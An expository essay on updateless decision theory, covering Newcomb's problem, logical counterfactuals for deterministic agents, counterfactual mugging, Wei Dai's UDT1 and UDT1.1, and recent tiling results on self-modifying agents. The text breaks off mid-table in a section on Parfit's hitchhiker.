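# Updateless decision theory and logical counterfactuals for agents facing perfect predictors

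## Newcomb's problem and why a perfect predictor makes it a problem about logic

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome depends on things it does not know. Textbook problems usually leave out predictors, which are other parties that form expectations about the agent's choice and set its payoffs to match. A perfect predictor is one that is never wrong. Anyone with a copy of a deterministic computer program can predict it perfectly by running it, though perfect prediction of people seems far-fetched.

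Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of procedures for agents in this position, first proposed by Wei Dai in 2009. A UDT agent chooses by its prior probabilities, without first updating on what it has observed, and it counts the logical consequences of its choice along with the physical ones. To do that, it needs a rule for what would follow from each option, including options that its program will never produce. Claims of this kind are logical counterfactuals, which describe what would be true if a mathematical fact, such as the output of a program, were different. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, judged that nobody yet had a satisfactory formal account of such claims. Newcomb's problem, which is forty years older than UDT, already shows why one is needed.

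### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already predicted the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this and knows that the predictor is reliable.

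| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, and in each column taking both boxes (the lower row) pays $1,000 more. An option that does better in every state of the world dominates its rival. But dominance reasoning can fail when the choice affects which state occurs. For example, a student might argue that she should not study because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Her mistake is ignoring that studying changes her chance of passing. Two-boxers reply that Newcomb's problem is different, because taking the transparent box cannot retroactively empty the opaque one.

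The case for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. Nearly everyone who takes one box finds a million dollars in it, and nearly everyone who takes both gets a thousand. An agent with no reason to think itself an exception should expect the same results. Philosophers remain divided, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one in a 2020 survey.

### Two ways of weighting the outcomes

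Both camps claim to maximize expected utility, the average of an act's possible outcomes weighted by probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each state s by its conditional probability given the act a, so that the best act is the one that would be the best news:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a and s)

Causal decision theory (CDT) weights each state by the probability of a counterfactual, "if I were to do a, then s would obtain", written a > s:

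U(a) = Σ P(a > s) × u(a and s)

Stalnaker (1980) proposed weighting outcomes in this second way in *Letter to David Lewis*, a note he wrote in 1972 just after discovering Nozick's puzzle. He reasoned that an act can be evidence for a state without helping to bring it about, and that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to act.

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever option the agent takes. The evidential values are then

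V(one box) = 1,000,000p

V(both) = 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, or when p is greater than 0.5005. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work through the case of a 90% predictor, where one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The predictor can be better at spotting one kind of agent than the other. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed that only the average of the two accuracies matters, and that one-boxing has the higher expected value when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Here r is 0.001, which gives 0.5005 again. If the agent values money in proportion to its amount, a predictor barely better than chance is therefore enough to make the theories disagree.

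For the causal values, let q be the probability that the million is already in the box. The act has no influence on the prediction, so q is the right weight for either option:

U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 for every q, regardless of p. Stalnaker accepted the odd-looking consequence that an agent who has just taken both boxes should bet that the opaque one is empty, but would have bet that it was full after taking only one. He saw no cause for regret, since a different choice would have changed the fair betting odds but not the contents of the box.

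The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the same split as a difference over how to divide up the possible states. CDT requires states that are causally independent of the act, such as "the million is there." EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of the act, such as "the predictor is right," which has probability p whichever act the agent chooses. With EDT's states, neither act dominates, because one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing otherwise, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 otherwise.

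### Who ends up rich

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so clever, they are not rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. By the time they chose, there was no million in front of them, and the riches were "reserved for the irrational". In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe gives this reply, telling her one-boxing rival that comparing their winnings is unfair because the rival had more money in front of her. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, doubts that average winnings can settle much. He argues that for almost any pair of decision theories, someone can construct a problem in which one predictably earns more than the other, and he describes a case with a sequence of choices in which EDT does worse than CDT.

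Lewis proved that no predictor can leave the million only for agents whose choice EDT condemns. Such a predictor would have been the obvious way to force one-boxers to agree with him, because it would have put them in the same position as two-boxers. If EDT condemned one-boxing, an agent who knew the predictor's policy would expect the million on taking one box, so EDT would favour one-boxing after all. If EDT condemned two-boxing, it would favour two-boxing by the same argument. If it condemned neither, the predictor would never leave the million, and EDT would favour two-boxing for the extra $1,000. A one-boxer can therefore consistently deny that foreseeable poverty ever goes with rational choice, and a two-boxer can consistently assert that it sometimes does. Lewis called this a standoff and did not think he had refuted either side.

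According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT's defenders concede that someone who expects to meet the predictor later has good causal reasons to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will affect the prediction. They still consider taking one box irrational when the time comes. UDT chooses the policy as a whole, which removes the gap between the disposition worth having and the act worth doing.

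### A twin and a lesion

Two further cases show why many people are unhappy with both theories. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical deterministic agents each choose in isolation whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent treats its twin's choice as fixed, with some probability q of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting 2q + 1, so it defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1. An EDT agent treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of its twin's, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

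Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is the same problem as Newcomb's. In his version, each prisoner can take a visible $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other declines the thousand. The other prisoner's choice thus plays the role of the prediction. Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners are. Soares and Fallenstein think the opposite. They argue that two identical programs cannot make different choices, so a comparison that relies on one cooperating while the other defects is a mistake.

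The smoking lesion problem supports the opposite conclusion. In this hypothetical, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion or gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is therefore evidence that an agent has the lesion or gene. If the pleasure of smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −100, EDT recommends abstaining whenever cancer is more than one percentage point more likely given smoking than given abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining would not remove the lesion or gene. Stalnaker used a variant of the case to argue for his formula. Cases like these prompted Lewis's complaint that noncausal decision theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

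Ellery Eells defended evidentialism by arguing that an agent with enough self-knowledge has no reason to avoid smoking. If the gene works through a craving, and the agent has already noticed the craving, then smoking gives no further evidence of the gene. Philosophers dispute how far this defence extends. On the straightforward reading of EDT, it recommends cooperating with a twin but not smoking in the lesion case, while causal decision theory recommends smoking but not cooperating. Functional decision theory (FDT), which treats the decision as the output of a mathematical function, is an attempt to recommend both cooperating and smoking.

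### The problem as a program

The prediction in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to come before the act. Lewis observed that all sides care only that the prediction is causally independent of the act, and that one made at the same time or afterwards would work as well. He took simulation as the model of a predictive process: the predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the predicament, and sees what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer.

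If the agent is itself a program, the replica can be exact. Two online posts on UDT, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, accordingly write Newcomb's problem as a world program, a program that represents the world and calls the agent's decision procedure as a part. In a slightly rearranged version, with A() returning 1 for one box and 2 for both:

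```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # the predictor runs A
    choice = A()                           # the agent runs A
    if choice == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The procedure A takes no input and uses no randomness, so both calls give the same answer. If A() returns 1, the first line fills the box and world() returns 1,000,000. If A() returns 2, the box stays empty and world() returns 1,000. The other two entries of the payoff table, $0 and $1,001,000, cannot occur because each would require a single computation to produce two different results.

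Suppose that A() returns 1. Then "A() = 1" is a mathematical truth, like "7 × 8 = 56". It follows from the text of the program, and Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, can prove it by following the run step by step. The statement "A() = 2" contradicts that theorem, so rearranging the boxes, money or predictors could not make it true.

Yet an agent that compares its options needs to know what world() would return if A() were 2. The material conditional, the ordinary "if" of mathematical logic, doesn't help, because "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q may be. Since "A() = 2" is false, "if A() = 2, then world() = 1,000" is true, but so is the same sentence with a payoff of 1,001,000 dollars or seven dollars.

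These absurdities are not just a quirk of the truth table, because they can also be derived step by step. Adding the supposition A() = 2 to the fact A() = 1 gives 1 = 2, and subtracting 1 from each side gives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by the difference between any two amounts of money shows that the difference is zero, so the two amounts are equal. The payoff of world() therefore equals seven dollars and every other amount. Logicians call this explosion, the principle that in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement.

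The usual decision theories also have this problem. EDT needs the probability of a state given A() = 2, and Soares and Fallenstein note that conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero. Giving the agent a little randomness avoids the division by zero but can cause a different error. In their example, an agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays have hit its hardware. Conditional on taking that action, it has good evidence that it is damaged, and it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. The action is correlated with damage, but that correlation has nothing to do with the action's merits.

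CDT fares better at first sight, because a causal theorist doesn't have to suppose anything false about mathematics. A stray particle could flip a bit just as the agent reaches for the boxes, so that its arm takes both although A() is 1. This is physically possible, and since the million is still there, the payoff is $1,001,000. Soares and Fallenstein object that this supposition varies the physical action rather than the algorithm's output. The question of which answer the algorithm ought to give concerns every place where it runs, including the predictor's computer, and the causal theorist's supposition doesn't address that. Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals doesn't help either. It evaluates a conditional at the nearest possible world where the supposition holds. If there is no such world, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the account makes the conditional automatically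 true, so every payoff again follows from the same supposition.

### Reliable predictors, perfect predictors and self-knowledge

A predictor's accuracy is separate from an agent's knowledge of itself and from whether the agent is deterministic, so the predictor's perfection alone does not explain the whole problem.

CDT and EDT already disagree when the predictor is reliable but imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an artificial agent whose programmers can predict its choice in a prisoner's dilemma with 90% accuracy. All four entries of the payoff table are then possible. An extra line in the world program could reverse the prediction one time in ten, but A() would still be deterministic, and "A() = 2" would be just as contradictory as before.

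A perfect predictor removes two entries from the table, and some people conclude that the choice is now plainly between a million and a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal theorist replies that certainty changes nothing, because a one-boxer is sure of the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. How good this reply is depends on what "never wrong" means. *Two-boxing is irrational* reports that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two founders of CDT, took an infallible predictor to be one that in fact always predicts correctly. A predictor can meet that definition even if it would have been wrong had the agent chosen otherwise.

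*Two-boxing is irrational* points out that English conditionals also allow a backtracking reading, on which we adjust the past to fit the supposition. For example, we can say of someone obsessive about sleeping eight hours that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their conditionals do not work this way. That stipulation is harder to maintain in the world program, where the predictor's guess and the agent's choice are the same computation, so the predictor's success is not just a matter of record. Holding the guess fixed while changing A()'s output means supposing that A() equals both 1 and 2.

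A person could face a perfect predictor without knowing what she will do. If she gives each option a probability above zero, the conditional probabilities are all defined, and EDT has her compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and take one box. She doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. An agent that has the source code of both itself and the world, as in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, is in a way worse off because it knows more. Every fact about the outcome already follows from that code. If the agent had drawn all the consequences, it would give probability zero to the option it doesn't take.

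Critics raised the human version of this difficulty with Lewis, suggesting that a subject might be certain, while deliberating, that he will do whatever is rational. Lewis replied that a subject who is still deliberating is not yet sure what he will do, so he must lack some self-knowledge, most plausibly about which standards of rationality he will follow. A program that has its own source code does not have this gap, but it can lack the result of a computation that has not finished. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that already follow from what one knows. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent it because it assigns probability one to every theorem.

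### What the untaken option would have paid

A deterministic program that does nothing more than pick the cheaper of two train tickets also has an option it cannot take. There the impossibility is harmless. The program's choice enters the world at a single point, so anyone can imagine the other ticket in its place and read off the price. In Newcomb's problem A() occurs at two points, and the payoff depends on how much of the world program the supposition is allowed to alter. If A() in fact returns 1, the possible readings of "if A() were 2" give these results:

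| Reading of the supposition | Value of world() |
|---|---|
| Change the agent's call and keep the predictor's | $1,001,000 |
| Change both calls | $1,000 |
| Material conditional | Every value |

An agent that relies on the top row will regard one-boxing as a mistake, and one that relies on the middle row will be content with it. Truth cannot settle which of these claims about the untaken option is right, because as material conditionals they are all true. Provability does not settle it either. Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes an agent, due to Vladimir Slepnev, that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = a, then the utility is u" and takes the action with the highest u. But PA can prove such a statement merely because the agent does not take action a, which makes the statement a spurious counterfactual.

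The agent's decision rule must also assign a payoff to each option before the agent knows which one its own program rules out. The agent uses these conditional payoffs to choose, and its choice settles which supposition was impossible.

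## Choosing a policy before looking at the evidence

Wei Dai's first version of UDT assumes that an agent can somehow estimate what each option would have yielded, and bases its decision procedure on those estimates. Dai published it in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post he wrote because he saw little hope that Eliezer Yudkowsky would soon publish his own "timeless decision theory". This version is now called UDT1 or UDT 1.0, because Dai revised it six months later.

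### Dai's procedure

The agent is a program with source code S. It receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other string Z. Most directly, any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and one can trace how this affects the rest of that program's run.

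Dai also counts consequences for programs that never call S. If a different subroutine S′ always gives the same output as S, then choosing S's output also determines the output of S′. The link can be looser, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs. A predictor that works out the agent's choice without running the agent's code is an example of such a program.

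The physical world is also modeled as a program that contains S. Since the agent may not know which program describes its world, S comes with a list P1, P2, … of programs that the agent cares about. Each program Pi has an execution history Ei, a record of everything that happens when it runs. A utility function U assigns a value to every combination of histories E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, U reduces to a probability for each program and a utility for each program's execution history.

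McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the remaining component as a function M, the "mathematical intuition". M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would have the histories E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For each pair of X and Y, these probabilities sum to 1. On receiving X, the agent computes for every possible output Y

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over all combinations of histories, and it returns the Y with the highest total.

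M is a placeholder for logical counterfactuals. Dai doesn't explain how to compute M's probabilities. He calls mathematical uncertainty an open problem and assumes the agent has a subroutine that deals with it somehow. McAllister treats even the question of whether M can read the world programs' source code as outside the formalism.

In Newcomb's problem, UDT1 takes one box if M changes the prediction along with the agent's choice, and both boxes if M holds the prediction fixed. Both versions of M satisfy McAllister's definition.

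### Learning without updating

When a Bayesian agent observes something, it discards the possibilities that the observation rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. UDT1 doesn't do this. If a world program never calls S with input X, and doesn't depend logically on what S returns for X, its history is the same whichever Y the agent picks. The program then adds the same amount to the expected utility of every Y, so the agent can ignore it without setting its probability to zero.

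Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent sees the list of colours drawn so far and states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The policy with the best average score over all orders of drawing is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. This gives 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two red balls, as Bayesian updating would. The results match because the agent's output for the history "red" affects its score only in runs that begin with a red ball, and the next ball is red in four ninths of those runs.

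An updateless agent therefore does not need to stay ignorant. Yudkowsky and Martín Soto agree in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Soto adds that the agent will let its actions depend on what it later learns if its prior favours doing so, but will refuse if, for example, other agents could exploit the dependence.

### Counterfactual mugging

An agent that updates and an agent that follows UDT1 act differently when the agent's response to one observation affects its payoff in worlds where it observes something else. Vladimir Nesov had described such a case in March 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly honest and accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 if asked.

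Nesov has Omega ask on tails. Dai's program has it ask on heads and starts the agent with $100. Slightly shortened, it is:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "give $100":
        balance -= 100
    if coin == "tails" and Omega_Predict(S, "heads") == "give $100":
        balance += 10000
    return balance
```

If M takes Omega's prediction to match what S really returns, the final balances are:

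| Output of S("heads") | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

UDT1 compares the averages even though its input is "heads", so it pays. CDT and EDT first condition on heads, which drops the tails column, so they compare $0 with $100 and refuse to pay.

EDT's refusal shows that the case tests something Newcomb's problem doesn't. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes one box because its choice is evidence about what is in a box it hasn't yet seen inside. Here, once the coin has landed heads, the prediction no longer affects any money the agent might receive, so even a strong correlation between prediction and choice makes no difference.

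To pay, an agent has to use its prior and also count the logical link between its output and Omega's prediction. Suppose M gives Omega's prediction a probability p of being "give $100" if S pays, and q if S refuses. Paying then averages 50 + 5,000p and refusing averages 100 + 5,000q, so paying is better only if p exceeds q by more than 0.01. The agent would therefore pay even if Omega were a fairly poor predictor. But if M holds the prediction fixed, as a causal theorist would, p and q are equal, and the agent refuses even though it hasn't updated on anything.

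Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show when evidence should matter. The agent stands to lose $10 on heads or gain $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some demonstration tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use those tosses to estimate the probability h of heads, and pay if 100(1 − h) > 10h, which means h < 10/11. If Omega instead pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of giving up the $10, across all the demonstrations it might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw, because its willingness to pay after one demonstration also raises its winnings after the others. The agent acts as if it had updated on the demonstration exactly when Omega's reasoning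 takes the demonstration into account.

### Two copies and the repair of 2010

UDT1 chooses an output for one input at a time. Dai had assumed this would automatically produce the best overall strategy, because UDT1 accounts for logical correlations between instances of itself. He reports an apparent counterexample in the discussion of *UDT1.01*, a later series of posts on UDT.

In his example, Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

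When UDT1 receives input "1", the value of choosing A depends on the probabilities M assigns to copy 2's choices. Copy 2 runs the same program on a different input, so it may choose differently. If M assigns probability 1 to the copies matching anyway, A and B are both worth nothing. If M treats copy 2 as equally likely to choose A or B whatever copy 1 does, A and B each have an expected total of $10. The options tie in both cases, and copy 2 faces the same tie. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and earn nothing.

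A suitable M would avoid this. If M predicted that copy 1 would choose A and copy 2 would choose B, copy 1 would calculate that A was worth $20 and B nothing, and copy 2 would calculate the reverse. But such an M would have to contain the solution to the coordination problem before the decision procedure began, and UDT1 includes no method for finding it.

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, chooses a complete policy f, a mapping from every input to an output. M now takes a policy in place of an input and an output, and the agent computes

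EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for every policy that it might be implementing. It picks the policy f* with the highest total and, on input X, returns f*(X). For the two copies there are four policies. The two that assign the same letter to both numbers earn nothing, and the two that assign different letters earn $20. Those two tie, but the calculation doesn't use the copy's number, so both copies break the tie the same way. If they settle on A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, each looks up its own number and they collect the money. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate expected utility again.

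Demski and colleagues give an example in which UDT1 can choose the worse of two coordinated answers. An agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is the second round, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks its other self will press green with probability g, then the expected payoff is 10g dollars for green and 5(1 − g) for red, so UDT1 presses red whenever g is below one third. UDT1.1 compares complete policies, so it presses green twice. UDT1 would also press green if the two rounds looked identical, because a single output would then determine both choices.

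The repair requires more computation, since two possible outputs and 20 possible inputs already give over a million policies to compare. M also remains undefined, and it must now estimate what would follow from every policy, although the program implements only one. A policy must specify an output even for inputs that can never occur, which causes further difficulties. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff depends on the output for a single input, so UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree.

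### Is it a mistake to pay?

The simplest argument for paying is that, before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more on average than refusing. The obvious objection is that an agent that has seen the coin knows it would be giving up $100 for nothing. Nesov made this objection as strong as he could by specifying that the deal will never recur and that the agent hears about it only after the toss. The coin is also deterministic, so there are few or no parallel quantum worlds in which it landed the other way. He then asked readers whether giving up the money for a "counterfactual benefit" counts as winning.

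One commenter answered by imagining that Omega instead tells the agent it would have paid $10,000, but its simulation of the agent refused to pay. An agent told this would wish it were the sort that pays, which means paying when asked. Another commenter objected that the agent's actual situation is different, because the coin has already landed on the losing side. The objection has some force. The imagined news shows that it is useful, before the coin lands, to be disposed to pay, and CDT's defenders could accept that, as they do for the disposition to take one box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly objects that FDT treats the million dollars an agent can see in a box as irrelevant to its choice.

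A second reader compared Nesov's case with a neighbour who buys a $100 lottery ticket on your behalf while you are out. Only two tickets remain and one wins $10,000, so it is an excellent bet, but he picks the loser and asks you to reimburse him. Most people would probably pay. Commenters pointed out that you have a continuing relationship with your neighbour, and that he presumably would have given you a winning ticket without first predicting whether you would reimburse him for a losing one. The comparison makes paying for an unlucky bet seem less strange, but it doesn't isolate the feature in dispute.

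In a symmetrical version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other outcome. An updateless agent gains $9,900 for certain. An agent that updates and regards its two possible responses as independent refuses each time and gets nothing. This version makes a better case for updatelessness because the updateless agent never loses money, so it can't be accused of sacrificing itself for a world that doesn't exist. However, an EDT agent might pay too if it takes its response to heads as evidence of how it would respond to tails. Raising the price on one side to $200 would weaken that inference.

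Dai's formalism suggests a more radical reply. The agent's utility function includes both runs, P("heads") and P("tails"), and doesn't mark either as real. An agent with those preferences gives up $100 in one run for $10,000 in the other, which is a good trade by its own standards. Dai suggests that a general decision theory should by default cover all mathematical structures, since they might all exist or the agent might care about them directly. This reply removes the objection only for agents that care about both runs. Someone who cares only about the actual world, and uses probabilities only to express ignorance about it, has no reason to accept the trade once the coin has landed.

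Choosing the policy that is best by the prior also requires a rule for how far back the prior lies. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega earns $4,950(1 − p) on average and refusing earns $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Defenders of paying reply that Omega's appearance is part of the problem, whereas No-mega is merely conceivable. But this reply uses the observation that Omega has appeared, and an agent that also used the observation of the coin would refuse.

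### Consistency over time

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would strictly prefer to commit in advance to a different choice from the one it will later make. EDT agents have this problem in counterfactual mugging. Nesov describes a contract that would charge the agent $1,000 for refusing Omega, making it cheaper to pay the $100. Before the toss, an EDT agent would pay up to $4,950 to be bound by such a contract. A UDT agent doesn't need one. Demski and colleagues make the same point about retaliation that also harms the agent. CDT and EDT agents may wish they could make a credible threat, but neither would carry it out if someone defied it.

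Changing one's mind is often consistent with one's earlier judgment. A person who cancels a picnic because of rain would have endorsed cancelling in the rain when she planned it. But the EDT agent refuses to pay after seeing the coin land on the losing side, even though before the toss it would have endorsed paying in that case. Its earlier and later judgments conflict, which doesn't show that the earlier one is right. A defender of updating can answer that the earlier agent wanted to pay only because it still had a chance at $10,000.

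A related argument is that a good decision theory shouldn't recommend replacing itself. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem, since a CDT agent that expects a predictor to examine it later would rather become a one-boxer. Soares and Fallenstein worked out that, at time t, CDT recommends modifying oneself to choose, from then on, whatever is best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at time t. An agent that makes this change on Monday would take one box if the predictor examines it on Tuesday, but both if the predictor examined it on Sunday.

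CDT agents would therefore not turn themselves into UDT agents, and they have reason to be updateless only about what happens after they modify themselves. An agent that updates and has already seen the losing toss would rewrite itself to pay future Omegas, but it has no reason to pay the one in front of it. The argument from self-modification thus gives someone who starts out rejecting UDT no reason to hand over the $100.

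### Paying as keeping a commitment

Some defenders of updateless behaviour say the agent pays because it earlier resolved to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. They don't claim that paying is rational at the moment of payment. On this account, ordinary decision theory would still study which acts are best for an agent at a given moment, and a separate theory of commitment would study which acts an agent should bind its later self to perform. People can make such resolutions, as when someone decides in the evening to get up early and then does so without wanting to.

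This reading has the advantage of counting the $100 as a real loss, just as someone who keeps an inconvenient promise is worse off for keeping it. But Nesov's agent had never heard of the game before the toss, so it can't have made a specific commitment to pay. For this account to work, the agent must have made a general resolution that covers unforeseen cases, and made it before the predictor examined the agent, because a later resolution could not have influenced the prediction. Nesov's discussion includes a version without any past promise, in which the agent works out on the spot what a consistent agent would have committed to. In that version, the commitment is only a way of describing UDT's calculation.

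A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* attributes the commitment to the agent's creator. The program returns the output that the creator would have put in a giant lookup table, given enough time and computing power. It pays Omega because paying maximized the creator's expected utility when the creator wrote the code. The prior therefore has a definite date, but that date depends on the program's history. Both versions still need M, because the agent has to know what would have followed from committing to each policy.

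### When updateless agents preserve their design

An agent that can rewrite its own code might remove the properties its designers chose it for. In *Seeking Collaborators*, the researcher Abram Demski describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. UDT seems like a good candidate for tiling because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem showing that it tiles before their own.

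They replace M with conditional probability. For each observation, their version of UDT 1.0 chooses the action a with the highest expected utility conditional on "I do a in response to this observation", without conditioning on the observation having occurred. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy in the same way. The approach relies on the agent not already knowing its policy, because otherwise the condition could be a contradiction.

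Some actions in their model are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in a certain way to other observations. Each has a harmless double that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or merely pretend to. Replacing every self-modification in a policy with its double, and making the responses it would have forced part of the policy, gives the "effective policy", which produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

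Their theorem for UDT 1.1 needs only the assumption of policy fairness, which means that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. For example, an environment may penalize an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++. Any self-modifying policy is then worth exactly as much as its effective policy, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. Realistic agents can't plan every response in advance. Demski and colleagues adopt a principle from Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that such results must allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do.

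Because UDT 1.0 makes each decision separately, it has a motive to modify itself when it faces coordination problems like the one with the buttons. A second theorem excludes such problems by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own action when considered singly. With this assumption and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues call the new assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions.

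Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 from five narrower assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and it can't force a further self-modification.
- Modifying itself is worth as much to the agent as performing the harmless double while already having the response that the modification would have forced.
- The agent is certain that the response it will find best for the other observation, taken alone, also belongs to the best pair of responses.
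- If the agent supposes only that its other response will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which response that is, it expects at least as much utility as the best pair would give.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know what UDT 1.0 will output.

The proof compares forcing a particular response with leaving the response to the later decision. The second assumption implies that a modification is worth no more than the best pair of responses. The fourth implies that the agent expects at least that much value from an unspecified response that belongs to the best pair. The third and fifth imply that this response is the one UDT 1.0 will choose, so the agent can do just as well by not modifying its code.

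Demski and colleagues present these results as mathematical sketches and acknowledge their limits. They compare the fourth assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also requires a probability distribution that can be used to reason about its own expectations. All the theorems use the agent's prior to evaluate self-modification, so they don't independently support that prior. Someone who thinks paying Omega is a mistake can accept every theorem and conclude that a UDT agent would not want to correct that mistake.

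Demski has since relaxed one of the restrictions. *Understanding Trust project update*, from early 2026, describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which drops the special class of self-modifying actions with certain effects and instead gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls this an incremental improvement. In *Abram Demski*, a profile for the research mentoring programme MATS, he says that perfecting decision theory is now a lower priority for him and that he studies trust between reasoners that do update.

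## Situations that a perfect predictor makes impossible

A policy assigns an output to every input, including inputs that an agent with that policy will never receive. In two standard problems, the agent's payoff depends almost entirely on its output for such an input.

### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Parfit's hitchhiker is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers it a ride to the city for $1,000. The agent can pay only once it reaches a cash machine in the city, and the driver can't enforce the deal. But she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and she leaves without the agent if she expects it not to pay. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

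Once in the city, both a CDT agent and an EDT agent see nothing to gain by paying. The EDT agent is already safe, so paying would only be evidence that it is $1,000 poorer. Both agents can predict this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there.

The other problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher (2006), is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the big box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. A CDT agent takes both boxes, as before. An EDT agent now does the same, because its choice gives no new evidence about a million dollars it can already see. An EDT agent would therefore pay to be blindfolded before seeing the boxes.

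Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems equivalent, and the payoffs bear this out. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes gives an outcome of the transparent-box problem:

| Hitchhiker | Payoff | Transparent boxes | Payoff |
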